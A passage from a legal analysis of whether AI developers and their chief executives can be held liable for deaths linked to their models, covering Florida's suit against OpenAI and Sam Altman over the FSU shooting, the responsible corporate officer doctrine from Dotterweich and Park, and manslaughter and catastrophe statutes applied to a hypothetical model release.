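To win on the negligence counts, Florida must show that OpenAI or Altman owed a duty to the people shot, failed to take due care, and thereby caused the deaths, even though someone else chose to kill. These are the hardest questions in those counts, and they have little to do with Altman's rank. The victims' families and survivors face the same questions in their own federal suits, where the arguments are further along. Vandana Joshi, the widow of Tiru Chabba, filed the first of these suits in May, with claims including negligence, defective design and failure to warn.

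People ordinarily have no duty to protect strangers from someone else's crime. The main exceptions are for those with a special relationship to the criminal or the victim, and for those whose own conduct created the danger. Florida applies the second exception fairly broadly. Under *McCain v. Florida Power Corporation* (1992), anyone who creates a foreseeable zone of risk must take reasonable precautions to protect the people in it. The federal judge in the Character Technologies case used much the same reasoning to find a duty, but the person who died in that case was the chatbot's user. Chabba was a visitor to the campus who, as far as the case is concerned, had no connection to ChatGPT.

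In a September motion to dismiss one of the suits, OpenAI argued that it had no means of knowing the gunman's plan and was not obliged to give a warning that might have stopped him (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). That is a good answer to the claim that OpenAI should have called the police, but a less complete answer to the claim that it should have built ChatGPT differently.

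How foreseeable the shooting was depends on how one describes it. Joshi said that "it was only a matter of time before it happened again", Fortune (2026) reported. That general claim has strong support, since OpenAI itself warned in 2023 that GPT-4 might give "advice on committing crimes". Under *McCain*, duty depends on this general kind of foreseeability. Causation requires a closer look at how this particular harm came about, and juries usually decide it.

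The two sides read the same conversations differently. Joshi's lawyers say that taken together they "would have led any thinking human" to conclude that Ikner was planning imminent harm, according to EIN Presswire's *LAWSUIT* (2026). Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) counters that ChatGPT gave neutral information in response to questions that were not obviously murderous. Many of the questions look harmless individually, but Florida says Ikner asked how many victims it would take to get national attention, when the student union was busiest, and what would happen after a mass shooting at his university. It is hard to read all of those questions as innocent. No person at OpenAI seems to have read them, so the issue becomes whether a careful developer would have built a system to connect them, which is the sort of decision executives make.

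Florida must also show that the deaths would probably not have happened without the negligence, or at least that the negligence contributed substantially to them. OpenAI says that ChatGPT supplied facts anyone could find in public sources. According to Joshi's complaint, Ikner got his guns from his stepmother, a sheriff's deputy. CyberScoop reported that Joshi's lawyers argue ChatGPT's unsafe condition was a "substantial factor" in the harm, which allows for several causes.

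Causation is even harder to prove in the claim against Altman, because the state has to connect the shooting to something he did. The state lists five people who used GPT-4o with what it calls devastating effect, and Ikner is not among them. Even if Ikner did use GPT-4o, Florida would still have to show that a few more weeks of tests in 2024 would have changed what ChatGPT told him in April 2025. OpenAI already knew that its models could give criminal advice, so Altman might have learned nothing new from longer testing. The state would do better to argue that he carelessly released a model with a known danger than that he failed to look for dangers.

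A deliberate killing by someone else usually breaks the chain of causation, unless the risk of such a killing is what made the defendant's conduct careless. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), Florida's Supreme Court held that a store that sold a rifle to a drunk man could be liable to the woman he then shot. The case helps the families only to a degree, because the store could see that the man was drunk. OpenAI argued in October that it is not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). If a court agrees that ChatGPT is not a product, the state's two strict liability counts may fail too, but a negligence claim does not require ChatGPT to be a product.

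OpenAI has also raised the First Amendment, which Joshi says cannot shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that after plaintiffs amended several of the complaints, OpenAI again asked the court to dismiss them on 25 November. That court's decision would not bind the Highlands County court, though the Highlands County judge would read it.

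### Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI knew much more about the attacker in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. It had flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account and suspended it months before the shooting in February 2026, but it alerted the police only after the shooting. Florida says nine people died.

In that case, OpenAI cannot simply say it did not know the user was dangerous. The remaining questions are whether spotting a dangerous user creates a duty to report them, and whether the police would have prevented the attack. OpenAI can argue that suspending the user was a real precaution. But it has shown it can do more. In another Florida case, it told the FBI about a man who had used ChatGPT to detail violent plans against his former partner, according to La Nación's *La nueva batalla judicial de Florida con la IA*.

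Under *White*, Altman would be liable only if he took part in the decision about the account, or perhaps in setting the rule for when staff call the police. More knowledge at the company does not automatically increase his liability. Florida does not allege that he took part in either, and it mentions Tumbler Ridge only briefly, as one of several violent episodes involving ChatGPT and as a case where the attacker used GPT-4o.

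### What the case can still settle

The two deaths at Florida State University, like the toll at Tumbler Ridge, are far below the mass-casualty thresholds in AI statutes and bills, which tend to be 50 or 100 deaths or serious injuries. The lawsuit therefore cannot test those laws. But negligence has no minimum number of victims, and a Florida appeal court could use this case to decide whether a chief executive who refuses more safety testing is "actively negligent", and whether a developer owes any duty to strangers whom its users attack. A settlement would leave both questions open, as it did with the Sacklers.

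The release example would be an easier case for Florida on almost every point. The warned chief executive refused five more weeks of testing, much as Altman allegedly refused his staff more testing, but she had a memo describing the danger that later killed 60 people. Tests for that danger might well have found it, so the state could connect her decision to the deaths, which it has not yet managed to do with GPT-4o. The killer's crime would also be less of an obstacle, because the possibility of such a crime was the reason for the tests. The misled chief executive would again point to the false report. The uninformed one could say that she had only general responsibility for safety, which in Florida would probably defeat the negligence claim unless her approval of the launch schedule counts as active negligence.

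## Food safety: liability for having the power to prevent a violation

Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, an officer's liability depends on her power to prevent a violation. The doctrine comes from two Supreme Court decisions on the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a 1938 statute that bans the sale of contaminated or mislabelled food and medicine. An uninformed chief executive's best answer to a negligence claim is that she had only general responsibility for safety. Under this doctrine, that answer could help to convict her, because general responsibility may show that she had the power to prevent the violation.

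### Dotterweich and two bottles of pills

Joseph Dotterweich was president and general manager of Buffalo Pharmacal, which bought drugs from manufacturers, repackaged them under its own label and sent them to doctors. Prosecutors charged him and the company over two bottles. One was labelled with the name of a standard formula but contained strychnine sulphate, which was no longer in the official version. The other held tablets of digitalis, a heart medicine, at less than half the stated strength. The Second Circuit's *United States v. Buffalo Pharmacal Co., Inc* (1942) records that Dotterweich had no personal connection with either shipment. He had only given staff a general instruction to fill doctors' orders.

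The jury convicted Dotterweich on three counts but could not agree about the company. The court fined him $500 on each count, suspended two of the fines, and put him on probation for 60 days. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, then overturned the conviction. It reasoned that if "any person" in the Act covered Dotterweich, it must also cover the clerk who packed the bottle, because the wording did not distinguish employees by rank.

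In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court restored the conviction by five votes to four. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that the Act protects people from dangers "largely beyond self-protection", and therefore puts the risk on anyone "standing in responsible relation to a public danger", even if that person is otherwise innocent. He reasoned that people inside the business at least have a chance to find out what the law requires, while the public is helpless. As for the packing clerk, Frankfurter said the offence covers those with a "responsible share" in the forbidden transaction. He refused to say which employees have one, and left that to prosecutors, judges and juries.

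Justice Frank Murphy, dissenting, objected that guilt is personal and that Congress had never clearly said otherwise. Early drafts of the Act had a clause on officers who "authorized, ordered, or did" the acts that made up a violation, but Congress removed it. That clause was close to the participation rule. According to the Senate report, it was not meant to punish officers whose subordinates broke the law on their own initiative while doing lawful work. The Court therefore allowed broader liability than the drafters had sought, and judging by this history, Murphy seems to have been right. In 1948 the Senate voted to limit criminal liability to wilful or grossly negligent violations, but the final bill left out this limit.

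### Park and the rats in the warehouse

John Park ran Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about rodents in the company's Philadelphia warehouse. Late in 1971 FDA inspectors found droppings all around the basement of the Baltimore warehouse and a hole chewed in a bale of lime jelly. The FDA wrote to Park again in January 1972. He consulted his vice-president for legal affairs, who told him that the head of the Baltimore division was already dealing with it. In March the inspectors found that the warehouse was cleaner but still had rodents and some contaminated food.

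Acme pleaded guilty to five counts. Park went to trial and testified that he had assigned sanitation to "dependable subordinates" and that he could have done nothing more constructive. On cross-examination he admitted that mostly the same people handled sanitation in both cities, and that the system "wasn't working perfectly". The jury convicted him. The Act allowed up to a year in prison, but the judge fined him $50 a count, $250 in total.

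An appeals court ordered a new trial, because the jury might have convicted Park without finding any "wrongful action" on his part. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three. Chief Justice Warren Burger held that the Act gives officers a duty to seek out violations and remedy them and, above all, a duty to set up measures that prevent them. He conceded that this was "demanding, and perhaps onerous", but thought the public could expect it of people who choose to run such businesses. Under his test, a prosecutor has to prove three things:

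1. **A violation of the statute.** Food stood in a building that rodents could enter. Nobody at the company need have known.
2. **The officer's responsible relation to the violation.** Her position gave her responsibility and authority over the matter that went wrong. A title alone is not enough, though the company's bylaws are evidence of what the title involved.
3. **Power that she did not use.** She could have prevented the violation or promptly corrected it, and she failed to.

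The prosecutor does not have to identify anything the officer did. Her failure to use her authority is what connects her to the violation.

### Powerlessness, and how much care is enough

An officer can defend herself by producing some evidence that she was powerless to prevent the violation, because the Act does not demand what is "objectively impossible". The prosecutor must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that she did have the power. The defence is narrow. Burger remarked that even if no president could control daily conditions in 874 shops, he might still be able to keep 16 warehouses clean.

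Park's defense was that he had delegated the job to people he trusted. The Court did not decide whether delegation could ever make an officer powerless to prevent a violation. But it held that the prosecution could rebut him with the 1970 letter, which had put him on notice that he could not rely on this system. An officer who has learned that her staff missed a danger at one site will therefore struggle to argue that she reasonably trusted the same staff at another.

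Judges have disagreed about whether this is strict liability. If it is, an officer is guilty whenever some step within her power would have prevented the violation, however careful she was. If the test is a demanding form of negligence, she is guilty only if she omitted a step that a reasonable person in her position would have taken. Burger's opinion supports both readings. He required "the highest standard of foresight and vigilance", and the only excuse he named was impossibility. But he also wrote that a responsible relation implies "some measure of blameworthiness", and he quoted an earlier judgment's statement that the accused can usually prevent such violations with "no more care than society might reasonably expect".

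Justice Potter Stewart thought the majority had adopted a negligence standard. "This is the language of negligence, and I agree with it," he wrote. He dissented because the trial judge had never explained that standard to the jury and in effect told jurors to find Park guilty if they concluded that he was guilty. The majority did not contradict Stewart's account of its test, which is some reason to accept it. Whether the standard is negligence matters a great deal to a careful officer whose subordinates deceived her, but it hardly matters in most of the reported cases, because the officer had received a warning and done too little about it.

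### DeCoster and prison without personal guilt

Dotterweich and Park paid small fines. In *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), the Eighth Circuit upheld jail sentences for Jack DeCoster, who owned Quality Egg, an Iowa company with five million laying hens, and his son Peter, its chief operating officer. The case concerned a 2010 salmonella outbreak that sickened at least about 1,940 people and possibly as many as 56,000, according to Food Safety News' *8th Circuit approves jail sentences for egg men in 2-1 ruling* (2016).

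From 2006 to 2010, some tests of the company's hens and barns found salmonella, and positive results became more frequent. The DeCosters had eliminated salmonella from their Maine farms with advice from consultants, whom they also hired for Iowa. But before July 2010 the company tested its eggs only once, in April 2009, when a restaurant that bought them had an outbreak, and the result was negative. After the 2010 outbreak, FDA inspectors found live rodents in the laying areas and manure piled to the rafters of one building. Investigators also learned that employees had falsified safety records and bribed an inspector.

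The company pleaded guilty to bribery and to two food offences. Father and son each pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, a minor crime, as responsible corporate officers. The government accepted that neither man had known the eggs were contaminated, and both men accepted that they had enough authority to detect and stop the sales. The trial judge sentenced each man to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine.

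On appeal they argued that prison would violate due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair treatment before the government takes away someone's liberty. Business groups supported them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *United States v. DeCoster* summarises their brief, which contrasted prison with the fines that the Supreme Court had allowed. The three appeal judges each took a different view:

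- Diana Murphy upheld the sentences. In her view the law punished the DeCosters for their own failure to prevent the violation, not for their employees' acts. A public-welfare offence needs no guilty mind, she held, if the penalty is relatively small, the conviction does not gravely damage the defendant's reputation and Congress intended the result. She also concluded that the DeCosters had been negligent, since they knew or should have known that the eggs needed more testing.
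- Raymond Gruender agreed with the result only because they had been negligent. He read *Park* as requiring negligence, partly because imprisoning an officer solely for a subordinate's act would raise serious constitutional doubts.
- Arlen Beam dissented. He found no valid precedent for imprisoning someone without a guilty mind, and doubted that the DeCosters had even been negligent. No law had required the company to test its eggs after positive results from its barns until July 2010, and it recalled hundreds of millions of eggs once the FDA alerted it.

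Two of the three judges objected to imprisoning an officer who had done nothing careless. Murphy, the third, did not have such an officer before her. The DeCosters asked the Supreme Court to overrule *Park*, but it declined to hear the case. They had agreed that the trial judge could sentence them on facts he found more likely than not, and he found them negligent by that standard. If a prison sentence is constitutional only when the officer was negligent, an officer who goes to trial will insist that a jury find negligence beyond a reasonable doubt.

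State prosecutors face similar limits. The Eighth Circuit cited decisions from Minnesota, Georgia and Pennsylvania against imprisoning people for offences that others committed. It also cited the federal appeals court that covers Florida, which requires "some form of personal blameworthiness more than a 'responsible relation'" before anyone goes to prison. Another federal court held that a felony conviction carrying up to two years in prison was too severe for an offence that requires no guilty mind. The doctrine can therefore support a short prison term for a careless officer, but not a sentence that reflects 60 deaths.

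### Fuel tanks and landfills: the doctrine in state courts

Civil penalties avoid the argument about prison, and state environmental agencies have used the doctrine to obtain very large ones. California and Indiana both apply a test that a Minnesota court drew from *Park* in *Matter of Dougherty* (1992). The state must show that:

1. the officer's position let her influence the company's policies or activities;
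2. her position was connected to the violation in such a way that she could have influenced the conduct that caused it;
3. her actions or inaction facilitated the violation.

The Indiana court called this a fair restatement of *Park*, but the wording is looser than *Park*'s, because far more people can influence a decision than have the authority to prevent it. For example, a safety adviser whose recommendation the chief executive may override can influence a release but can't stop it.

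The California Court of Appeal's *P. v. Roscoe* (2008) concerned a family company whose underground tank leaked more than 3,000 gallons of petrol in Galt. The county sent repeated notices that the clean-up was late and inadequate. John Roscoe, an officer and director, opened them, took them for form letters and passed them to an employee, who referred them to a consultant. Nobody checked whether the problems had been fixed. A prompt clean-up would have cost about $400,000, but a state fund had already spent $1.5 million.

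The district attorney sued, and the trial court held John and Ned Roscoe liable, together with the company, for $2,493,250 in civil penalties. Most of this came from daily penalties of $500 or $1,000 that accumulated over years. The Roscoes argued that the statute penalised the tank's "operator", which was the company, and that the doctrine belonged to criminal law. The appeal court rejected both arguments. It found "operator" ambiguous, but noted that the legislature had passed the law to protect public health and had repeatedly widened its definitions. It also held that the doctrine applies whether the penalty is civil or criminal. *Catching the Rabbit*, a law review comment on the case, notes that California courts had readily used the doctrine for crimes but had been slow to use it in civil suits.

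The trial court faulted the Roscoes for not using "all objectively possible means" to discover, prevent and remedy violations. That standard is harsher than negligence, since a reasonable officer does not do everything possible. The appeal court repeated the phrase with approval. But the Roscoes had supplied only part of the trial record, so the court had to presume that the evidence supported the findings against them. They had also ignored so many warnings that they would probably have been liable under an ordinary negligence test.

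In the Indiana Supreme Court case *Commissioner, Indiana Department of Environmental Management v. RLG, Inc.* (2001), the state was trying to collect from RLG, an insolvent company that ran a landfill. RLG had polluted the groundwater and broken its agreements to fix the problem. A court ordered it to pay $5,000 a day, a total of $3,175,000. Lawrence Roseman was RLG's only shareholder, director and officer. The lower courts had not held him liable because they saw no evidence that he was personally involved.

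The Indiana Supreme Court held Roseman liable for the full amount because of his actual role, and said that his offices and shares together would not have been enough. He had directed work at the site and signed the permit application as the responsible party, citing his own experience of running a landfill. A bulldozer operator also swore that Roseman had ordered him to dump rubbish outside the permitted area. Because Roseman was also a participant, the case does not show whether Indiana would impose a penalty this large on an officer who had merely failed to act.

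Under Indiana's environmental statute, the state must prove that a responsible officer aided a violation knowingly or intentionally to prosecute him, but it need not prove any state of mind to impose civil penalties. The court also observed that officers' personal liability may be "largely academic" if a solvent company reimburses them. That is a serious weakness where the employer is a large AI developer, unless the statute forbids reimbursement.

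### Why the doctrine needs a statute

The doctrine is hard to apply to AI mainly because it creates no duty of its own. When a company has broken a statute, the doctrine extends liability to the officers who could have prevented the violation. If no statute forbids releasing a badly tested model, there is no violation for them to prevent. Florida can sue Sam Altman for negligence without such a statute, because negligence is a common-law wrong, but it could not use *Park* without one.

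Nor will just any statute do. Courts have looked for the features below.

| Feature of the statute | In the decided cases | In a law on frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| It protects health or safety from a danger that people cannot guard against themselves | Patients cannot test their pills | The victims of an attack may never have used the model |
| It forbids or requires something definite | No contaminated food in interstate trade; clean-up plans due by a deadline | No release before specified tests are complete |
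| It requires no guilty mind | The food law punishes innocent shipments | The legislature says that fault is unnecessary |
| Its wording can include individuals | "Any person"; "any operator" | "Developer" includes people who control a release |
| Any criminal penalty is modest | A maximum of one year in prison for a first offence | A misdemeanour, alongside civil penalties |

The first feature should be easy to satisfy. The third is harder in states that follow the *Model Penal Code*, which requires at least recklessness when a statute doesn't specify a degree of fault. Federal courts have been more willing to treat silence about fault in food and drug law as deliberate. The fourth would be open to dispute if a statute mentioned only companies, and a court interpreting a new AI law would not have the long history of amendments that helped the court in *Roscoe*. A legislature can avoid these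 arguments by expressly defining the officer's duty and the degree of fault required, as some workplace safety laws do. It is unsettled whether any current state AI statute can support the doctrine.

Some proposals would make developers pay for harm without necessarily prohibiting the conduct that caused it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for states, would impose strict liability on frontier developers for catastrophic harm. But *Park* depends on an officer's failure to prevent conduct that the law forbids, so applying it would require a prohibition, such as a ban on releasing untested models, rather than just a duty to pay for harm.

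Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, proposes a new crime that draws partly on *Dotterweich* and *Park*. A company would be guilty if an AI system it developed and deployed caused harm above a set threshold, unless the company proved that it had taken reasonable precautions. Slabe rejects strict criminal liability because convicting a careful developer would weaken the condemnation a conviction is supposed to express. The proposed crime is aimed at companies. A legislature that wanted it to cover officers too would have to say whether each officer could rely on the company's precautions or had to prove her own.

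### The doctrine applied to the release example

Suppose a state forbids anyone to release a frontier model before completing prescribed tests of whether it can help with biological weapons. The statute requires no guilty mind. A violation is a misdemeanour punishable by up to a year in prison, and the state can also seek civil penalties.

The company broke this law by releasing the model after one week with the tests unfinished. The state would not have to prove that the release caused the 60 deaths, the hardest part of Florida's negligence case. The chief executive had authority over the release date and could have prevented the violation by waiting five more weeks. Designating someone else to sign off releases would not protect her as long as she kept the power to overrule that person, just as Park was still responsible for sanitation after delegating it. Several people can be liable for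 the same violation, so a head of safety with authority to block the release would also be at risk.

The warned chief executive has no real defence. She was more than negligent, so even Gruender would have allowed a prison sentence.

The uninformed chief executive would probably be guilty too, although the participation rule might well have protected her. She had the power to delay the release even though she did not know about the memo. Under *Park* she also had a duty to set up measures that would prevent violations, and she had not done so, because the company had no reporting line for urgent safety warnings. That failure is good evidence of negligence, which would help the state if it sought a prison term.

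The best argument for the doctrine is that it stops rewarding executives for not finding out about violations. Tsetis (2026), who co-founded a company that sells hair-growth supplements, writes from experience in *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* that personal liability makes leaders ensure that problems "reach you early". He now invests in AI companies and wants their leaders to face personal liability too. But his examples are leaders who knowingly release dangerous systems, ignore or underfund their safety teams, or hide problems. Most of these involve knowledge, so he may not want a rule as broad as *Park*.

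Whether the misled chief executive is guilty depends on which reading of *Park* a court adopts. On the strict reading she is, because she could have asked to see the test results herself. On the negligence reading she can again point to the false report, and the state would look for an earlier warning like Park's 1970 letter, such as a previous model that the same team had wrongly passed. Without such a warning, the due-process objection to imprisoning her would be at its strongest. A civil penalty would be easier to defend, and a court that took "all objectively possible means" literally would probably impose one.

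An officer's liability also depends heavily on what the statute forbids. She can nearly always make sure that her staff finish a list of tests. If the law instead banned the release of any model that could help someone make a pathogen, she might argue that compliance was objectively impossible because no test can rule out that risk, although she could always have withheld the model. The DeCosters' case suggests that courts would be sceptical of her argument, since the sentences stood even though Beam pointed out that salmonella is a risk inherent in egg farming.

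The drawback of a law about testing is that the offence is the same whether 60 people die or nobody does. The deaths might raise the sentence, but only up to the low maximum for an offence that requires no guilty mind. A prosecutor would have to use homicide law to convict the chief executive of causing the deaths.

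## Fires and explosions: manslaughter and state catastrophe crimes

Homicide law lets a state charge an officer for the deaths themselves, and the sentences can be long. But prosecutors must prove more about the officer's state of mind than the food statute requires, and must connect the officer's conduct to the deaths. The best-known American example is the prosecution of a nightclub owner who was in the hospital when his customers died.

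### Welansky and the locked exits

Barnett Welansky ran the Cocoanut Grove in Boston through a company he completely controlled. He spent most evenings there until 16 November 1942, when he fell ill and went into hospital. Twelve days later a sixteen-year-old employee lit a match in the basement bar to see a light bulb, and an artificial palm tree caught fire. The fire killed 492 people.

Many of them died at exits that would not open. *Commonwealth v. Welansky* (1944), the judgment on his appeal, describes the door at the top of the basement stairs, which should have opened when someone pushed its bar. Firemen found it locked with a separate key, which staff kept in an office desk. A coat rack blocked another door, and Welansky had personally ordered staff to keep a service door locked. He had also built a new lounge without the fire doors shown in the plans the city approved. Between 900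 and 1,150 people were in the club that night, though Welansky put its reasonable capacity at no more than 775.

A jury convicted him on 19 counts of manslaughter, and the judge sentenced him to between 12 and 15 years in prison. Prosecutors relied on involuntary manslaughter and did not claim that he had meant to hurt anyone. In Massachusetts, that crime requires "wanton or reckless conduct". The state's highest court defined this as intentional conduct that is highly likely to cause someone substantial harm, whether or not the defendant intends the harm.

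Such conduct is usually an act, like firing a gun. An omission counts only if the defendant had a duty to act, and Welansky had one because he invited paying customers into premises that he controlled. He broke that duty by deliberately leaving the exits as they were. Prosecutors did not have to prove that he had recognised the danger. In Massachusetts, someone who knows facts that would alert a reasonable person to a danger is treated as knowing of the danger itself, so a man may be reckless "although he himself thought he was careful". But the court also held that the state's common law requires at least recklessness, so gross negligence is not enough.

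Welansky's absence did not help him, because he had set up the arrangements and testified that he knew "the same system" would continue without him. The jury acquitted his brother and an employee, who had taken over some of his duties. The court insisted that criminal guilt is personal, so prosecutors had to show that the failure was Welansky's own and not that of someone to whom he had entrusted the exits. This requirement makes delegation a much better defence to manslaughter than it was for John Park, the supermarket president who was convicted despite relying on "dependable subordinates", but Welansky had entrusted the exits to nobody. Prosecutors also showed that the club's wiring was defective, but the court said this could not have supported a conviction, because Welansky neither knew of the defect nor had reason to.

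A prosecutor would struggle to establish the same duty in an AI case, since a developer does not invite the victims of a user's attack onto its premises. But the prosecutor might not need to prove a duty, because releasing a model is an act, not an omission. A duty would matter more if, after the release, an officer learned that users were getting dangerous help and did not withdraw the model.

### Warner-Lambert and the unexplained spark

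The Massachusetts court reasoned that fire is always a danger in a crowded place, so it was enough that Welansky had recklessly disregarded his customers' safety "in the event of fire from any cause". It did not ask whether he should have foreseen a boy with a match. New York's highest court took a different view when prosecutors charged the makers of a chewing gum.

Warner-Lambert's factory in Long Island City used a powder, magnesium stearate, to stop gum from sticking to its machines. The powder is normally harmless, but a dense enough cloud of it can explode. In February 1976 the company's insurer warned that the dust in the air was dense enough to explode and recommended an exhaust system and safer electrical equipment. Executives decided instead to phase out the powder by modifying the machines. By November they had modified one, and the factory was still using about 500 pounds of powder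 a day. On 21 November two explosions killed six workers and injured dozens more.

Prosecutors charged the company and four individuals, including the vice-president for manufacturing and the director of corporate safety, with criminally negligent homicide and second-degree manslaughter, which in New York means recklessly causing death. The New York Court of Appeals dismissed every charge before trial in *People v. Warner-Lambert Co* (1980). The court accepted that the defendants knew of a "broad, undifferentiated risk of explosion", and it assumed that this risk was substantial and unjustifiable. But nobody could say what had ignited the dust. One expert blamed sparks from a machine breaking up, and another thought that liquid nitrogen, used as a coolant, had condensed oxygen out of the air. The court found no proof that the defendants had foreseen, or should have foreseen, the physical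 cause of the explosion.

The prosecutors had argued that it did not matter what ignited the dust, and that the executives would have been guilty even if an intruder had lit a match. The judges replied that this would make the executives guarantors of safety until they had removed the dust. Their ruling relied on *People v. Kibbe*, in which robbers had abandoned a drunk man beside an unlit road in freezing weather and a passing car killed him. Under *Kibbe*, a defendant's conduct must be a "sufficiently direct cause" of death, a stricter test than in a civil lawsuit. The judges explained that the passing car was foreseeable, but a stray bullet from a hunter's rifle would not have been.

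The New York rule seems too generous to the executives. The insurer had warned them about exploding dust, which is what killed the workers, and the dust needed to be removed because nobody could control every spark. Judges in the state have continued to disagree about how to apply the rule. In *People v. Roth*, the majority thought the cause of another explosion was too speculative, even though a fire investigator was 99.9% certain that a high-pressure washer had set it off. A dissenting judge considered this ample evidence.

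In the release example, *Warner-Lambert* would help the warned chief executive less than it helped the gum executives. A memo had warned her that the model might help people make a pathogen, and a user got that help. If the company kept records of his conversations, they could show how the model contributed, whereas the gum factory explosion destroyed much of the evidence of its cause. Her defense would be stronger if the harm had taken a form that nobody had described to her, because knowing that frontier models are dangerous in general is much like the gum executives' knowing about the dust. Unfortunately, the rule makes an executive who commissions detailed risk assessments easier to convict than one who settles for vague ones.

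Both cases involved accidents. In the release example, a prosecutor would also have to address the role of a deliberate killer. That is already a serious obstacle in Florida's civil suit against OpenAI, and it would be a larger one under New York's stricter test.

### Film Recovery and the wrong combination of charges

Prosecutors in Illinois went further and charged executives with murder. Film Recovery Systems extracted silver from used X-ray film at a plant in Elk Grove Village by soaking it in open vats of sodium cyanide. In February 1983 a worker named Stefan Golab collapsed there and died of cyanide poisoning. Witnesses testified that the plant was badly ventilated, that workers suffered headaches and vomiting, and that nobody had told them they were handling cyanide.

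In 1985 a judge convicted the company's president, Steven O'Neil, and the plant's manager and foreman of murder. Each received 25 years in prison. Under Illinois law at the time, it was murder to kill someone by acts that the killer knew created a strong probability of death or great bodily harm. The judge also convicted the three men of reckless conduct towards 14 other workers, and Film Recovery and a sister company of involuntary manslaughter, which also requires recklessness.

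An appeals court overturned all the convictions in 1990, finding them "irreconcilable" because the crimes required different states of mind (Los Angeles Times, 1990). Under Illinois precedent, someone who acts knowingly does not also act recklessly, and prosecutors had used the same conduct to prove both. Illinois judges a company's state of mind by that of its senior managers, so the companies' convictions failed for a related reason: if the managers had acted knowingly, the companies had too. The court thought the evidence strong enough for a retrial and left prosecutors to decide whether to seek one.

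The reversal concerned how prosecutors combined the charges, so it does not protect executives from homicide law. While the appeal was pending, the Illinois Supreme Court also ruled that federal workplace safety law did not prevent such prosecutions. But a state that charges an AI company and its chief executive over the same release should settle on one account of what she knew. Murder would be the wrong charge in any version of the release example. The managers of Film Recovery ran a plant where the air made people ill, whereas even the chief executive who was warned had no reason to think anyone's death was probable.

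### Three catastrophe crimes

Some states have separate crimes for disasters, most of them based on section 220.2 of the *Model Penal Code*. The section's three offences are causing a catastrophe, recklessly risking one, and failing to prevent one. The ways of causing a catastrophe include explosion, fire, flood, building collapse, the release of poison gas or radioactive material, and any other means of causing potentially widespread injury or damage. Pennsylvania divides the offences between sections 3302 and 3303 of its criminal code. New Jersey's version is section 2C:17-2, *Causing or risking widespread injury or damage* (New Jersey Revised Statutes, 2024).

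| | Pennsylvania | New Jersey |
|---|---|---|
| Causing | By a listed means or "any other means"; a first-degree felony if intentional or knowing, second-degree if reckless | "In any manner"; a second-degree crime if purposeful or knowing, third-degree if reckless |
| Risking | Recklessly creating a risk "in the employment of" dangerous means; a third-degree felony | Recklessly creating a risk, even if no harm follows; a fourth-degree crime, or more serious if hazardous materials are involved |
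| Failing to prevent | Knowingly or recklessly failing to take reasonable measures that would not put her in substantial danger; a second-degree misdemeanour | The same, without the exception for danger to herself; a fourth-degree crime |
| Harm covered | "Widespread injury or damage", with no set number | Serious injury to five people, or damage to five homes or to a building that normally holds 25 people |

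These thresholds are far below those in AI statutes and bills. North Dakota's is ten seriously injured people, according to FindLaw's *Release of destructive forces*. The 60 deaths in the release example would qualify in all three states. Even the shooting at Florida State University, with eight victims, might qualify in New Jersey.

Failing to prevent a catastrophe is the most useful offence against an officer who let a danger continue, because it expressly covers omissions. New Jersey Courts' *Knowingly or Recklessly Failing to Take Reasonable Measures* (2005), a set of standard instructions for juries, lists what the prosecutor must prove:

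1. The defendant failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or limit widespread injury or damage.
2. Either she knew that she was under an "official, contractual or other legal duty" to take them, or she "did or assented to" the act that caused or threatened the harm.
3. She acted knowingly or recklessly.

Approving the dangerous act is enough to meet the second element, even if the officer had no earlier duty. A chief executive who signs off on a release has assented to it. A chief operating officer who learns from a memo why a launch is wrongful and stays silent is harder to convict, because silence may not be assent. The prosecutor would look for a duty that she knew about. A head of safety might have one if her employment contract makes her responsible for stopping dangerous releases. A voluntary safety framework probably does not create a legal duty by itself, but a statute that made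 a named officer responsible for stopping dangerous releases would.

The instructions do not list an actual disaster as an element of the offence, so a New Jersey prosecutor could try to bring the charge after a near miss. The defence would cite Pennsylvania's highest court, which has said that that state's almost identical offence applies only if the catastrophe happens.

### The nightclub on Pier 34

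Pennsylvania's leading case also involved a nightclub, which Michael Asbell and Eli Karetny ran on Pier 34 in Philadelphia. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania's *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Eli Karetny* (2005) sets out the prosecution's evidence. In 1995 engineers recommended rebuilding the pier, but the two men refused because of the cost and soon stopped paying to have it monitored. On the morning of 18 May 2000, after the pier had moved about eight inches in two days, an engineer told them it would probably collapse between eight and nine that evening. Karetny had employees cover the cracks with steel plates, a rug and flowerpots, and the nightclub opened as usual. The pier collapsed at about eight, killing three women and injuring 43 other people.

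Prosecutors charged both men with involuntary manslaughter, risking a catastrophe and failing to prevent one, among other crimes. A trial judge dismissed the charge of risking a catastrophe, and in *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Eli Karetny* (2003) a divided Superior Court of Pennsylvania agreed. The majority reasoned that the defendants had not "employed" the collapse of a building, as a reckless demolition crew might. It considered their disregard of a known danger a "classic case" of the lesser offence, failing to prevent a catastrophe.

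The state's Supreme Court restored the charge and a related conspiracy charge. The two charges carried up to 14 years in prison, according to *Felonies restored in pier collapse* (Soteropoulos, 2005). The judges held that a jury could find that the men had employed a dangerous means by advertising the club, opening it to the public and hiding the cracks. A means need not appear on the statute's list or be dangerous in itself, as long as it could cause a catastrophe. The court decided only that there was enough evidence for a trial, but it read the statute broadly.

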